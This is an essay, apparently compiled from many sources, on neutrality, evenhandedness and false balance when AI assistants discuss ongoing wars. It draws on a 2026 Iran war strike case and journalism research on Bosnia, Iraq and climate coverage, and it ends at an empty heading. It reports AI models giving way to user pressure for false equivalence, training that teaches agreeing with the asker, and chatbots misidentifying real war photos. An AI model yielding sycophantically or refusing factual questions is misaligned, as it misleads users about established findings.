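# Neutrality and accuracy when AI assistants discuss ongoing wars

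## What neutrality, balance and accuracy mean when an assistant is asked about a war

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about wars that are still under way. Two of these wars were in the news every week at the end of 2026. Russia was still bombarding Ukraine, and Associated Press' *Russia launches massive missile and drone attack on Ukraine* (2026) reported at least eight deaths from one night in November. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February. Governments on each side of these wars give the public different accounts of the same events, and an assistant has to decide how to handle the differences.

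Suppose a user asks who bombed the school in Minab. On the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit an elementary school in that southern Iranian city and killed 156 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. Independent investigators, using satellite images and witness accounts, concluded that US forces had fired the missiles. Sources involved in the US military's inquiry agreed. But four months later, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings, according to Associated Press' *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026).

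An assistant can say that the United States carried out the strike on the Minab school, but whether it was a war crime is a legal question that depends on further facts, such as what the attackers knew about the building and what they did to check. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed war crimes, which is a lower bar than a conviction. Nearly nine months after the strike, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) treated American accountability under the laws of war as a question in its own right. A flat verdict that the US committed a war crime also leaves out how the facts were established. An assistant that habitually gives such verdicts would have given one on the first afternoon, when it could only have guessed.

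An assistant could also summarise both sides equally, saying that Iran blames the United States, that the United States has not accepted responsibility, and that accounts differ. This at least tells the user Washington's position. Each statement is defensible, but the user would still believe that the matter is wide open. This is false balance, which means presenting two claims as closer in credibility than the evidence makes them.

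The assistant could also refuse to answer because it does not take positions on ongoing conflicts. A refusal makes no false statement about the strike, but it withholds a finding that anyone can look up and helps any party that would rather the question went unanswered. Declining to name a culprit is reasonable when nobody knows yet, as long as the assistant says that is why.

A better reply would say that a US missile hit the school and describe the evidence. It would add that, as of the latest reports, Washington had not published its inquiry, and it would treat whether the strike was a war crime as a separate question.

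### Four terms that people run together

*Neutrality* is taking no side between the parties to a conflict. *Evenhandedness* is applying the same standards of evidence, tone and effort to each side, whatever conclusions follow. *Accuracy* is saying what the evidence supports, with the confidence it supports. *Objectivity as method* is testing claims by procedures that do not depend on the reporter's sympathies, an idea that owes much to the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who wanted reporters to gather information the way scientists do. A detached tone is something else. A reporter can copy out a ministry's press release in the calmest prose imaginable, and an angry reporter can check everything. (War reporters have argued for decades about how much detachment the job requires.)

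Two other strikes from the Iran war show how equal standards can produce unequal conclusions. On the day of the Minab attack, missiles hit a sports hall in Lamerd, also in southern Iran, and killed at least 21 people. US Central Command denied responsibility and accused Iran, but *The New York Times* and BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking unit, concluded that the weapon was an American Precision Strike Missile. On 18 March, a missile came down beside a beauty salon in Beit Awwa, in the West Bank, and killed four Palestinian women. The Palestinian Authority thought a stray Israeli interceptor was the likely cause. Israel blamed Iran, and several international news organisations confirmed that the missile was Iranian. Counting Minab, that makes two findings against the United States and one against Iran. Whether the investigators were fair depends not on that tally but on whether they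 would have accepted the same evidence if the countries had been reversed.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) applies that idea by giving a model two scenarios under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The facts are identical, but the countries swap roles as aggressor and target. A judge then rates the inconsistency between the two answers from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions. Differences in length or wording count only if they change how a country is portrayed, judged, defended or blamed. This isolates evenhandedness well, though a model could pass by being wrong about both countries in the same way. Conversely, an answer can be uneven even if every sentence is true, for example if it gives the names and ages of one side's dead children and only a number for the other's.

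Measurements of current systems suggest that these qualities vary separately. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to political and news questions for source quality, factuality and neutrality, meaning freedom from politically skewed framing. Each of the four leading models tested failed in a different pattern, which a single "bias score" would have hidden. The fact-checkers marked a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it, and marked all other claims true, including ambiguous ones. This rule avoids penalizing answers over legitimate disagreement, but it works less well for war coverage, because many claims are ambiguous in the first week of a war and an assistant could state them as fact without losing points. Accuracy as defined above is stricter, because overconfidence counts as an error.

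The right form of neutrality also depends on what the user asked. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which draws its editorial standards from interviews with senior experts, sets a separate standard for each type of question instead of a single definition. In the Minab case, "Who fired the missile?" is a factual question, and the assistant should answer it. "Why did Iran bomb its own school?" is loaded, and the assistant should correct the premise first. "Write the strongest case for the Iranian government's position" is a request for advocacy, so a one-sided response is appropriate. "Should the United States pay compensation?" asks for a value judgement, so laying out several views makes more sense than it does for the question of who fired the missile.

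In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, Kryshtal (2026) objects to evenhandedness as a standard for discussing war. Kryshtal criticizes the AI company Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which rewards a model for presenting multiple perspectives on contested questions. Kryshtal argues that this approach suits everyday politics but does harm once international law has assigned responsibility for an atrocity. In Kryshtal's experiments, many models drew false equivalences when users pressed them for "balance". This is a good objection to giving both sides equal space, but a much weaker one to applying equal standards of evidence, since a court's finding carries the same weight whichever side it goes against.

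### How an assistant produces an answer

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that full neutrality is impossible, partly because bias enters through the training data, the design of the system and the setting in which people use it. It recommends that developers aim for approximations of neutrality instead.

A language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, so what it says about a war reflects patterns in that writing, not a separate file of checked facts. Whoever published most, in the most languages, has the most influence. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini rate twenty statements about the Ukraine war in 112 languages. Their combined answers favoured Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in some than in others. The common lean does not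 show that the models are wrong, because Chupilkin's labels record which side an argument favours, not whether it is true. The variation is harder to defend, because the facts of the invasion are the same in Swedish and in Mandarin. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have reached the training text, but does not trace any particular narrative through it.

The next stage is training on preferred behaviour, in which people or other models compare possible answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. This training teaches an assistant when to hedge, when to refuse and when to set out two sides. The raters' politics can influence what it learns, and a rule that sounds fair can also introduce bias. "Present both sides of controversial topics" is sensible advice about tax policy, but it would produce the misleading summary of Minab. The training can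 also teach a model to agree with whoever is asking. Kryshtal offers this as one possible reason why models give way under pressure, but notes that nobody has yet verified the link.

The company running the service can then add operator instructions, which are placed ahead of the conversation and which users usually do not see. These instructions can set the tone, rule out topics or specify which sources to trust. The operator can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model. Owners sometimes announce that they want a different slant. The German broadcaster DW reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, said he would rebuild it because it had become too politically correct. Users have little way of telling whether such a change came from training, instructions or both.

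To answer questions about recent events, many assistants search the web and base the answer on the pages they find. Slant can then come from the search ranking or from a data void, a question on which so few reliable pages exist that unreliable ones dominate the results. Even when a reliable page exists, an assistant may still get the answer wrong. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put false stories to several chatbots before and after publishing its fact-checks. In a case about AI-generated pictures of the Earth, Grok and one Gemini model later used the fact-check to answer correctly, while two other Gemini models kept repeating the error.

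In Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?*, a researcher named Diesbach says accuracy is "not the goal" of such systems. That is a fair description of the first step of training, in which the model learns what people tend to write. Developers have to add any checking afterwards. The claim goes too far for an assistant that searches, cites its sources and has been trained to be truthful.

### Why an ongoing war is harder than a past one

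An assistant asked about the killings at Srebrenica in July 1995 can rely on rulings by the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal and the International Court of Justice, both of which found genocide. Those rulings came years after the killings. During a war, an assistant seldom has such a ruling and must work from evidence that is still coming in.

Access is the most obvious obstacle. Fighting and official restrictions keep reporters away from places they need to see. Iranians have also had internet blackouts, which is one reason so much of what outsiders know about the war comes from satellites. The parties control access to much of the evidence. Iran controls the ground at Minab, and the Pentagon holds the findings of its own inquiry. Even the number of dead in Iran is disputed, with the human rights organisation Hengaw counting 7,650 and the Iranian health ministry 3,528.

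Early reports also change. The first Iranian news stories about the school reported five deaths, with more expected. Local officials said three strikes had hit the building, and investigators later confirmed two. An assistant that retrieves one page from February and another from September will find different numbers. If it ignores the dates, it may present an ordinary correction as a dispute between the two sides.

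Some of the early material is fake, and a side that spreads a fake may still be right about what happened. *AI on the frontlines*, from the European alliance of public broadcasters (EBU), gives the example of a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag published by the Iranian embassy in Austria. A detection tool showed that it was made with Google's AI, but the massacre in Minab was real, and so was American responsibility for it. In the other direction, social media users claimed that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had admitted to the attack, though no official source had said so. They also doubted that so many children would be in class on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. An assistant that chose whom to believe based on who had last been caught lying would have got Minab wrong.

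Accuracy also depends on the model's cut-off date, the point at which its training text ends. A model whose text stops in December 2025 has no information about the Iran war unless it searches. *Incident 1493* in the AI Incident Database concerns a genuine photograph of graves prepared for the Minab victims, which Gemini and Grok reportedly identified as disaster imagery from Turkey or Indonesia. They may have matched it to older pictures of mass burials, though this is a guess. Grok also misidentified a July 2025 photograph of a starving child in Gaza as one from Yemen in 2016. According to Arab News, internet users then accused the French newspaper *Libération*, which had printed the picture, of manipulation. Such errors misinform the person asking and give others a reason to dismiss real evidence.

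### How many people use chatbots for news

The best current figures on chatbot use for news come from a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which the University of Oxford says covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source. Growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported no rise in Britain or the United States. The survey covers news in general and does not measure how often people ask chatbots about wars.

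Chatbot use is more common among young people (17% of the youngest age group, against 5% of the oldest) and at the political extremes (15 or 16%). Among users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 20% of the public as a whole.

How people use chatbots for news matters more here than how many do. The most common use, reported by 42% of users, is asking a follow-up question about a story. A third ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which in wartime is the hardest judgement to make. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so by their own account fewer than half of users do so regularly.

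People also get AI answers outside standalone chatbots. Google puts AI-written summaries above many of its search results. In Britain it does not show them on searches for the latest news, but a search for the background to the Iran war can still bring one up.

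## False balance: how equal treatment misleads, and what experiments found

The two-sided summary of the Minab strike misleads because it presents two claims at similar length and in a similar tone. A reader with no other information takes this as a sign that the claims have roughly equal support, so the weaker claim seems more credible than its evidence warrants, and the stronger claim seems less credible.

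The psychologist David Rapp uses a medical example in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022). If 99 doctors told you to have surgery and one disagreed, you would probably listen to the 99. A programme that interviews one doctor from each side makes the split look even. Rapp says people who see such a pairing may doubt that experts agree, become confused about what is true, or settle on whichever claim is more comforting. In a war, the more comforting claim is often that one's own side was not responsible.

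### Boykoff and Boykoff's study of climate coverage

Much of the research on false balance goes back to *Balance as bias*, in which Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. They found 3,543 news articles, excluding opinion pieces and letters, and read a sample of 636. They sorted the 340 of these that dealt with the causes of warming into four groups.

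In 53% of those articles (179), the view that humans were contributing to warming got about as much attention as the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to what scientists thought. About 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and another 6% left those doubts out.

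In 1988 and 1989 most of the newspapers' coverage emphasised the human contribution. Coverage became more evenly split in 1990, the year the UN-sponsored climate panel published its first assessment, even though scientists were becoming more confident. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to the politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who were good at getting quoted. One of these sceptics told a news agency in 1995 that by 2000 the greenhouse theory would probably be seen as the century's biggest scientific gaffe. Boykoff and Boykoff also cite an earlier explanation, that reporters quote such people because they use balance as a substitute for checking claims when they have neither the time nor the expertise to check.

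The study has two weaknesses. First, it counted articles and did not measure what readers believed. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), a post on the blog Inkstain, pointed out that surveys had repeatedly shown the American public accepting the scientific consensus. Second, the study treated balance on policy as bias. In 78% of 367 articles about what to do about climate change, proposals ranging from voluntary to mandatory action got roughly equal attention. Boykoff and Boykoff called this bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, mandatory measures. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), on the same blog, accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that the study mixed up scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. That objection is correct and also applies to wars, where an even account of the arguments for and against sending one side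 more weapons does not mislead readers.

### What readers infer from two quotations

Experiments can test how false balance affects readers, which the newspaper count could not show. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016), all participants saw a table with the exact split of expert opinion. Some also saw one comment from an expert on each side, and knew that the comments had been chosen to represent each side once. The comments should not have affected anyone who relied on the table.

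In one experiment, 393 Americans each judged how far a panel of economists agreed on one of four statements. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of them. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two, about robots and the minimum wage. Adding a pair of opposing comments lowered the perceived agreement on the near-unanimous statements and made little difference on the divided ones. It also made people less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. However, when participants predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree, the distortion was not statistically significant.

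Koehler also ran three experiments on film reviews, with almost 800 people in total. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films and guessed its overall score out of 100. Those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews were slightly worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. In the first experiment, their average guess for the acclaimed films was 88.4, against 90.0 for people who saw only the counts. The gap was wider (84.0 against 88.9) in the experiment where people had to rate each excerpt before guessing. These effects are small, but news stories rarely print an exact tally of the experts, and readers usually pay more attention to the quotations than to a background sentence about consensus.

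One possible explanation is that people are bad at discounting a quotation even when they know why somebody picked it. Two opposed quotations may also make a question look evenly divided, which pulls estimates towards the middle, or the disagreement may make readers less sure of everything. Koehler did not set out to separate these explanations.

The experiments measured what people thought experts believed, not people's own beliefs, but other research connects the two. *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes an experiment in which support for environmental policies fell significantly when people read that scientific agreement was, for instance, 80% instead of 98%.

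A bigger difficulty in applying this to war is that Koehler deliberately chose subjects on which people had no strong opinions, while people who follow a war often have very strong ones. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* cites a study in which climate misinformation had the most effect on conservatives and none on liberals. If the same is true of wars, false balance would mainly give a respectable reason for doubt to people who already wanted to doubt a finding.

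### What repairs the damage

One remedy is *weight-of-evidence reporting*. The communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody proposed that reporters find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience, without having to decide for themselves what is true. They can still include both views. The BBC has adopted this approach, according to the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*. Wikipedia has a similar due-weight rule, which gives views space based on their support in reliable sources.

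Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested whether stating the expert consensus counteracts false balance, in three experiments on climate change. Participants read claims that climate change was not a problem, either alone or paired with the views of climate scientists. The claims lowered participants' estimates of expert agreement even when paired with a scientist's view, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. But the estimates did not fall among participants who then read a statement about the broader expert consensus, and some of their beliefs moved towards the scientific position.

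That is a better result than Koehler got from exact figures, which at best reduced the problem. The format may be the reason, since a plain sentence saying where the experts stand is harder to overlook than a table of percentages. The order probably doesn't explain the difference, because perceived agreement was the same whether Koehler put the table before or after the comments. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies (2016)* reports a more modest benefit, with the technique removing some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

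Giving the better-supported side more voices does not seem to be enough to correct false balance. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) ran three experiments with 887 participants, using a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. They compared a panel of three vaccine advocates and three deniers with a panel of five advocates and one denier. They found no evidence that outnumbering the denier protected viewers' attitudes, even when every guest spoke. A short warning about false balance before the debate did help. The participants were highly educated, many of them university students, so other audiences may respond differently. Still, the result is a reason for an assistant not to rely on citing five sources for one claim and one for the other. It should say which claim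 has better support and why.

Leaving a dispute unresolved can also make readers doubt their ability to find the truth. Raymond Pingree gave 538 students one of four versions of a short, invented news story about a fictional health care bill, according to Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports* (2011). Opponents in the story claimed that the bill would cost far more than estimated and that it duplicated an existing programme. Two versions left these claims unresolved, and two supplied facts showing who was right. Among students interested in the issue, those who read an unresolved version were less confident that they could find out the truth about politics in general.

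Settling disputes can also have side effects. Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), in *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs*, found that it could correct readers' beliefs and improve their opinion of the article, but that readers with little interest in the subject became less confident about finding the truth. In its summary of the experiment, the American Press Institute suggested further tests on disputes where the facts clearly favour one side, which is the case that matters most at Minab.

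None of these participants was talking to a chatbot. Unlike a newspaper reader, a chatbot user can ask which government is right, but this helps only if the assistant's second answer is better than its first.

### Why denial pays when the reporter splits the difference

False balance also affects what the parties say in the first place. Suppose a strike kills 40 people. The attacked country's government says 50 died, the attacker says nobody did, and a reporter who wants to be fair reports the midpoint, 25.

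| The country that was hit says | The attacker says | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 50 | 40 (the truth) | 45 |
| 40 (the truth) | 0 | 20 |
| 80 | 0 | 40 |

If the attacker denies everything instead of giving an honest count, the reported toll falls from 45 to 25. The other government has an incentive to exaggerate. If it gives the true figure while the attacker denies everything, the reported toll is half the real one, so it would have to double its count for the reported toll to be correct.

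Trusting the attacker less reduces the reward for lying but doesn't remove it. If the reporter gives the attacker's figure a weight of *w*, where ½ gives the midpoint and 0 means ignoring it, denying all 40 deaths instead of admitting them lowers the reported toll by 40 × *w*. The temptation to lie is greatest after the deadliest strikes, because the gain grows with the number of deaths. At the midpoint, denying 400 deaths lowers the reported toll by 200.

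Few reporters calculate an average of conflicting death tolls, but an assistant that writes "reports range from zero to 50 deaths" can have much the same effect if readers assume the truth is near the middle. The assistant can avoid this by basing the figure on evidence that neither government controls, such as a list of names checked against hospital and burial records. If the list has 40 names, the assistant should give the death toll as 40. It can still include the official figures as each government's claim.

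Interest groups have long known that they can benefit from inventing a dispute. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan that industry opponents of climate action drafted in 1998, with a proposed media budget of $600,000. One of its measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, which the campaign could increase without persuading any scientists.

### What can stand in for expert consensus in a war

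A reporter covering climate change can look up what scientists have concluded from decades of research, but nobody has studied a strike that happened this morning. The people who know most about it are often in the two armies, and both sides may have reasons to lie. At first, a reporter or an assistant therefore can't rely on expert consensus and has to look for other evidence.

Fragments can identify a missile and narrow down who could have fired it, for example when only one side has that model. Craters and blast damage give clues to the weapon's size and the direction it came from. Satellite images can show when a building was hit and what stood next to it. Investigators who reach the site can interview survivors and collect the names of the dead.

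All of this evidence can mislead. Someone may have moved or planted the fragments, satellites pass over only at intervals, and witnesses may be afraid of whoever controls the town. Confidence should come mainly from agreement between kinds of evidence that are independent of each other and of both parties. Ten officials repeating the same intelligence report add no evidence beyond the report itself. At Minab, what sources inside the US military's inquiry said carries extra weight because it went against their own side.

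The equivalent of a consensus statement would then be a sentence about the evidence: specialists identified the fragments as a missile that only one of the two armies uses, and that army denies firing it but has published nothing to support the denial. Readers may respond differently to such a sentence than to one about climate scientists. Koehler left open how much the effects of false balance vary by subject.

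Sometimes there is neither a consensus nor a substitute for one. In the first hours after an attack, there may be no images and no outsiders at the site. One party may keep investigators out for months, or both armies may use the same weapon. Physical evidence is also little help with some questions, such as whether a commander knew that a building was a school. If two claims are equally well supported, giving them equal space is accurate.

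Even then, an assistant should do more than list the claims. It can explain that no independent investigator has reached the site and say what evidence would settle the matter. That gives the user a reason for the uncertainty, which Pingree's unresolved stories did not. (How to put a number on the remaining doubt is a separate problem.)

### Iraq's weapons and the case for balance

Weight-of-evidence reporting depends on someone correctly judging how strong the evidence is for each side, and defenders of balance doubt that reporters can do this reliably. Boykoff and Boykoff themselves quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who regards giving both sides equal weight as a fundamental check on bias in political and social reporting. Their own study supports this doubt, because they treated a policy question as settled. Koehler also suggests that norms of balance may matter more than ever when people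 can choose news that confirms what they already think.

The claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003 are the best example on this side of the argument. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. Other agencies believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium, but specialists at the Energy Department doubted it. Saddam Hussein's government, which had hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors in the 1990s, denied having any banned weapons.

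On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He added that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. In 2004 the American-led search team reported that it had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

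Some reporters, notably at the Knight Ridder newspaper group, had written about the doubts before the war, but many others had treated them as marginal. In May 2004 the editors of *The New York Times* told readers that the paper had displayed alarming claims prominently and had sometimes buried later articles that questioned them. A reporter who left out every claim that most officials rejected would have left out these doubts, which turned out to be correct.

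This shows that reporters should not suppress dissent, but not that they should give each side equal space. A reporter who took the midpoint between the American and Iraqi governments' claims would have concluded that Iraq had a modest arsenal, which was also wrong. Conventional balance would have meant quoting a spokesman for each government, but the dissent worth hearing came from people who had examined the tubes, the documents or the sites. A reporter following the evidence had a better chance of finding them.

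The agreement among the agencies was also weaker than it looked. Their claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed. Reporters did not know this because the evidence was secret. Even a careful reporter who asked in October 2002 what most experts thought would have got the wrong answer. When governments keep their evidence secret, outsiders cannot check it as they can check climate scientists' published data, so an assistant should be much slower to dismiss dissent that comes with reasons.

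An assistant asked about Iraq's nuclear programme in the second week of March 2003 could have said that most US agencies believed Iraq was reviving it, that some government specialists disputed this, and that inspectors in Iraq had found no sign of a revival. That answer favours the dissenters because they had better evidence. Chemical and biological weapons were harder to judge, because inspectors had found no stockpiles but could not account for everything Iraq had once possessed. A good answer would have left open whether Iraq still had any.

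## Objectivity and moral clarity: the dispute among war reporters

Many of the reporters who wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had followed the ordinary rules of objective reporting. They named the officials behind each claim, quoted them and kept their own opinions out of the story. Critics blame the rules for failures like this one, while defenders blame reporters who follow the rules without checking the claims. War correspondents have argued about this more bitterly than most journalists, partly because they have met the victims.

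### Procedures that protect the reporter

The American sociologist Gaye Tuchman, in *La objetividad como ritual estratégico* (the Spanish translation of a 1972 article), called objectivity a "strategic ritual". She argued that reporters, who work under deadlines and risk libel suits and reprimands from their bosses, protect themselves by following procedures they can point to if somebody complains. In one of her examples, a senator says that the United States is behind the Soviet Union in developing a certain missile. The reporter can't check this before the deadline, but can quote both the senator and an official who denies it, and let readers decide. If the senator turns out to be wrong, the reporter can answer that the story only quoted him.

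Quoting both men protects the reporter whether or not the missile gap exists. Other procedures on Tuchman's list, such as adding evidence for a claim, do more for the reader. Her study explains why reporters value these procedures but doesn't measure how often following them produces false stories.

Jay Rosen, a press critic at New York University, attacks the pose that goes with the procedures, which he calls the "view from nowhere", a phrase he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Richard Salant, a former president of CBS News, once said its reporters presented stories "from nobody's point of view". Rosen thinks reporters who talk like this claim authority they haven't earned, treating a position halfway between two parties as proof of good judgement. He wants them to disclose their own viewpoint and explain how they know what they know. The explanation matters more in a war, because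 readers can judge a claim if they learn which fragments the correspondent saw and who else examined them. Learning that the correspondent dislikes the Iranian government only helps them discount the story a little.

### Which disagreements reporters balance

A reporter who quotes both sides has to decide who the sides are. In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American newspaper and television coverage of the Vietnam War, the media scholar Daniel Hallin divided political views into three spheres according to how journalists treat them.

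| Sphere | How reporters treat the views in it | A view from the early Vietnam War |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | As common sense that needs no reply | The United States should resist communism |
| Legitimate controversy | With balance between the recognised parties | The United States should bomb more heavily |
| Deviance | As odd or dangerous, or not at all | The United States has no right to be in Vietnam |

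The rule of balance applies only to legitimate controversy. Early in the Vietnam War, a reporter could carefully balance those who wanted more bombing against those who wanted less, while readers seldom saw a serious argument against the war as a whole. Coverage became more critical as officials and members of Congress became divided over the war, especially after the communist Tet offensive of early 1968. Hallin's evidence suggests that reporters mostly followed a split that had already opened among politicians, which contradicts the popular belief that hostile television reporters turned the country against the war.

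In 1990, the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed a more general rule, which he called *indexing*: journalists match the range of opinions in the news to the range in mainstream government debate. Bennett tested it on four years of *New York Times* coverage of American aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Critics of the aid appeared often while Congress resisted President Reagan's policy. They appeared less often in 1986, when Congress gave way, although polls still showed that most Americans opposed the aid.

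Together, Hallin's and Bennett's findings explain how a press can seem balanced while reflecting its own government's view. If the government and the opposition both support a war and disagree only about the number of troops, a reporter can give each of them half the story and still leave out the case that the war is a mistake. A reporter in the enemy capital can do the same with that country's politicians, and the two stories might agree on almost nothing even though each gives equal space to government and opposition.

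Iraq fits this pattern fairly well. In October 2002, both houses of Congress voted by large majorities to authorise force, and the Democratic leader in each house supported it. A reporter would have found less dissent among senior politicians than among the specialists who had examined the aluminium tubes. Knight Ridder's reporters relied heavily on sources further down the bureaucracy.

Indexing describes where reporters get their range of opinion, but it doesn't show that the range is wrong, since politicians sometimes agree because the evidence is good. Strong evidence can lead reporters to go beyond that range, though it may have to be very strong. Bennett and two colleagues found that even after the photographs of prisoners at Abu Ghraib came out in 2004, leading American newspapers mostly used the administration's word "abuse" rather than "torture".

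### Bosnia and the journalism of attachment

Bosnian Serb forces besieged Sarajevo from 1992 to 1995. Martin Bell was the BBC's main television correspondent there and was wounded while reporting. In a series of radio talks in 1997, he called for a "journalism of attachment". Prospect (1997) quotes him as saying that it "cares as well as knows" and refuses to stand neutrally between victim and oppressor. Bell also said it "does not take sides" and deals in truth.

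It is hard to see how one reporter could do all of this. In his last news broadcast from Bosnia, in April 1996, Bell told viewers that those who threaten force must be willing to use it and to bear the casualties. In Prospect's *Martin Bell* (2004), an interviewer asked whether a reporter who was sure that EU membership harmed Britain could likewise call for withdrawal on the news. Bell replied that this was a columnist's job, and that his own remarks came out of three and a half years' experience. That experience had certainly taught him what shelling does to a city, but a reporter can spend years under fire without learning whether outside force would end the shelling with acceptable losses.

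Bell never explained how reporters should choose what to be attached to, as the magazine had complained in 1997. That choice may depend partly on budgets. The Spectator (1995) observed that correspondents in Bosnia naturally wanted their story to lead the news, while thousands of deaths in Azerbaijan, Armenia, Afghanistan and Algeria went unfilmed because it cost too much to get there.

CNN's Christiane Amanpour, who also covered Bosnia, takes a more careful position. Amanpour (2016) told an audience of journalists that she believed in "being truthful, not neutral". She said she had learned in Bosnia never to equate victim with aggressor, because a reporter who does so becomes an accomplice. She has also called objectivity "our golden rule", according to Mediaite's *Christiane Amanpour Recalls Moment She Came Up With 'Be Truthful, Not Neutral'*. By that she means hearing all the evidence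 without rushing to equate the parties. Her rule is close to evenhandedness as defined earlier and, unlike Bell's broadcast, doesn't involve recommending a policy.

Some of Bell's colleagues disagreed with him. Allan Little of the BBC agreed with Bell that outsiders should have intervened, but told Prospect that a BBC reporter could not be an advocate. Little wanted to show that the Serbs' drive for territory was the main cause of the war, and then let the audience draw its own conclusion. Fergal Keane, whose emotional broadcasts had made him famous, said he had grown tired of "heart on the sleeve journalism" and was proudest of programmes that carefully laid out facts.

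Roger Cohen, who covered the siege of Sarajevo for *The New York Times*, crossed the lines to interview the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, both later convicted of genocide. In Gulf News' *George Floyd, Tom Cotton and the outcry over ‘both sides’ journalism*, Cohen writes that they were convinced the Serbs were the victims. He doubts that he was objective and says his goal was "to describe evil", but he could describe what these men believed because he had interviewed them.

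### What British newspapers printed about Bosnia

Bell, Little and others recalled arguing against a consensus that Bosnia's war came from ancient hatreds and was therefore nobody's fault. Western governments had a motive to encourage that idea. The Los Angeles Times' *A War on Information in the Balkans* argued in January 1994 that calling all sides equally bad eased the consciences of governments that had decided to stay out.

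The media scholar Philip Hammond, a critic of attached journalism, checked this memory against what newspapers printed. In *When Frames Collide*, he found that British papers were blaming Serbia within weeks after the war began in April 1992. They reported that the American and German governments held Serbia responsible, and editorials in the *Guardian*, *Independent* and *Times* said much the same.

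Hammond also read 999 articles from four British dailies, published in four periods between 1992 and 1995. Of the 162 that mentioned "ethnic cleansing", 116 attributed it to Serbs, 25 to Croats, 8 to Bosnian Muslims and 13 to no one. Of the 41 that mentioned genocide, 37 attributed it to Serbs and none to Croats or Bosnian Muslims.

Serb forces did carry out most of the expulsions, so these counts do not show that the papers were unfair. Hammond's evidence about wording is more troubling. Articles tended to describe expulsions by Serbs as a "policy" or a "strategy", and those by Croats or Muslims more often as "frenzy" or revenge. This was misleading, at least for the Croats. The UN's Yugoslavia tribunal later convicted six Bosnian Croat leaders over an organised plan to remove Muslims from territory the leaders wanted.

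In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina region in Operation Storm. Hammond says that the offensive drove out more than 200,000 Serbs. The American ambassador denied that this was ethnic cleansing, British papers mostly avoided the term, and a *Guardian* writer welcomed the offensive. The legal question was harder to settle than Hammond's account suggests, since the tribunal convicted two Croatian generals over the expulsions and its appeals judges then acquitted them by three votes to two. Still, the same newspapers would probably not have been so restrained if Serb forces had emptied a Croatian region in a few days. Reporters who had correctly identified the Serb side as the main aggressor in the war seem to have found it harder to see Serb civilians as victims.

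The attached reporters were also closer to official opinion than they believed, at least about blame. In 1992 the four papers published 560 items containing the phrase "ethnic cleansing", all but one of them after a State Department spokeswoman used it on 14 May. Reporting also influenced officials. When a UN commission assigned responsibility for ethnic cleansing, most of the sources it cited were news reports, so its findings were not fully independent confirmation of what newspapers had reported.

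Hammond's figures are consistent with some of what Little remembers. A foreign minister could blame Belgrade in public and still tell colleagues that the Balkans were hopeless, and counting labels would miss the second message. An earlier study by Gregory Kent did find that British coverage treated the war as an ethnic quarrel in "every single report". But Kent counted any mention of "the Serbs" or "the Croats" as a sign of this, and nearly any war report would meet that test.

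### How "moral clarity" changed hands

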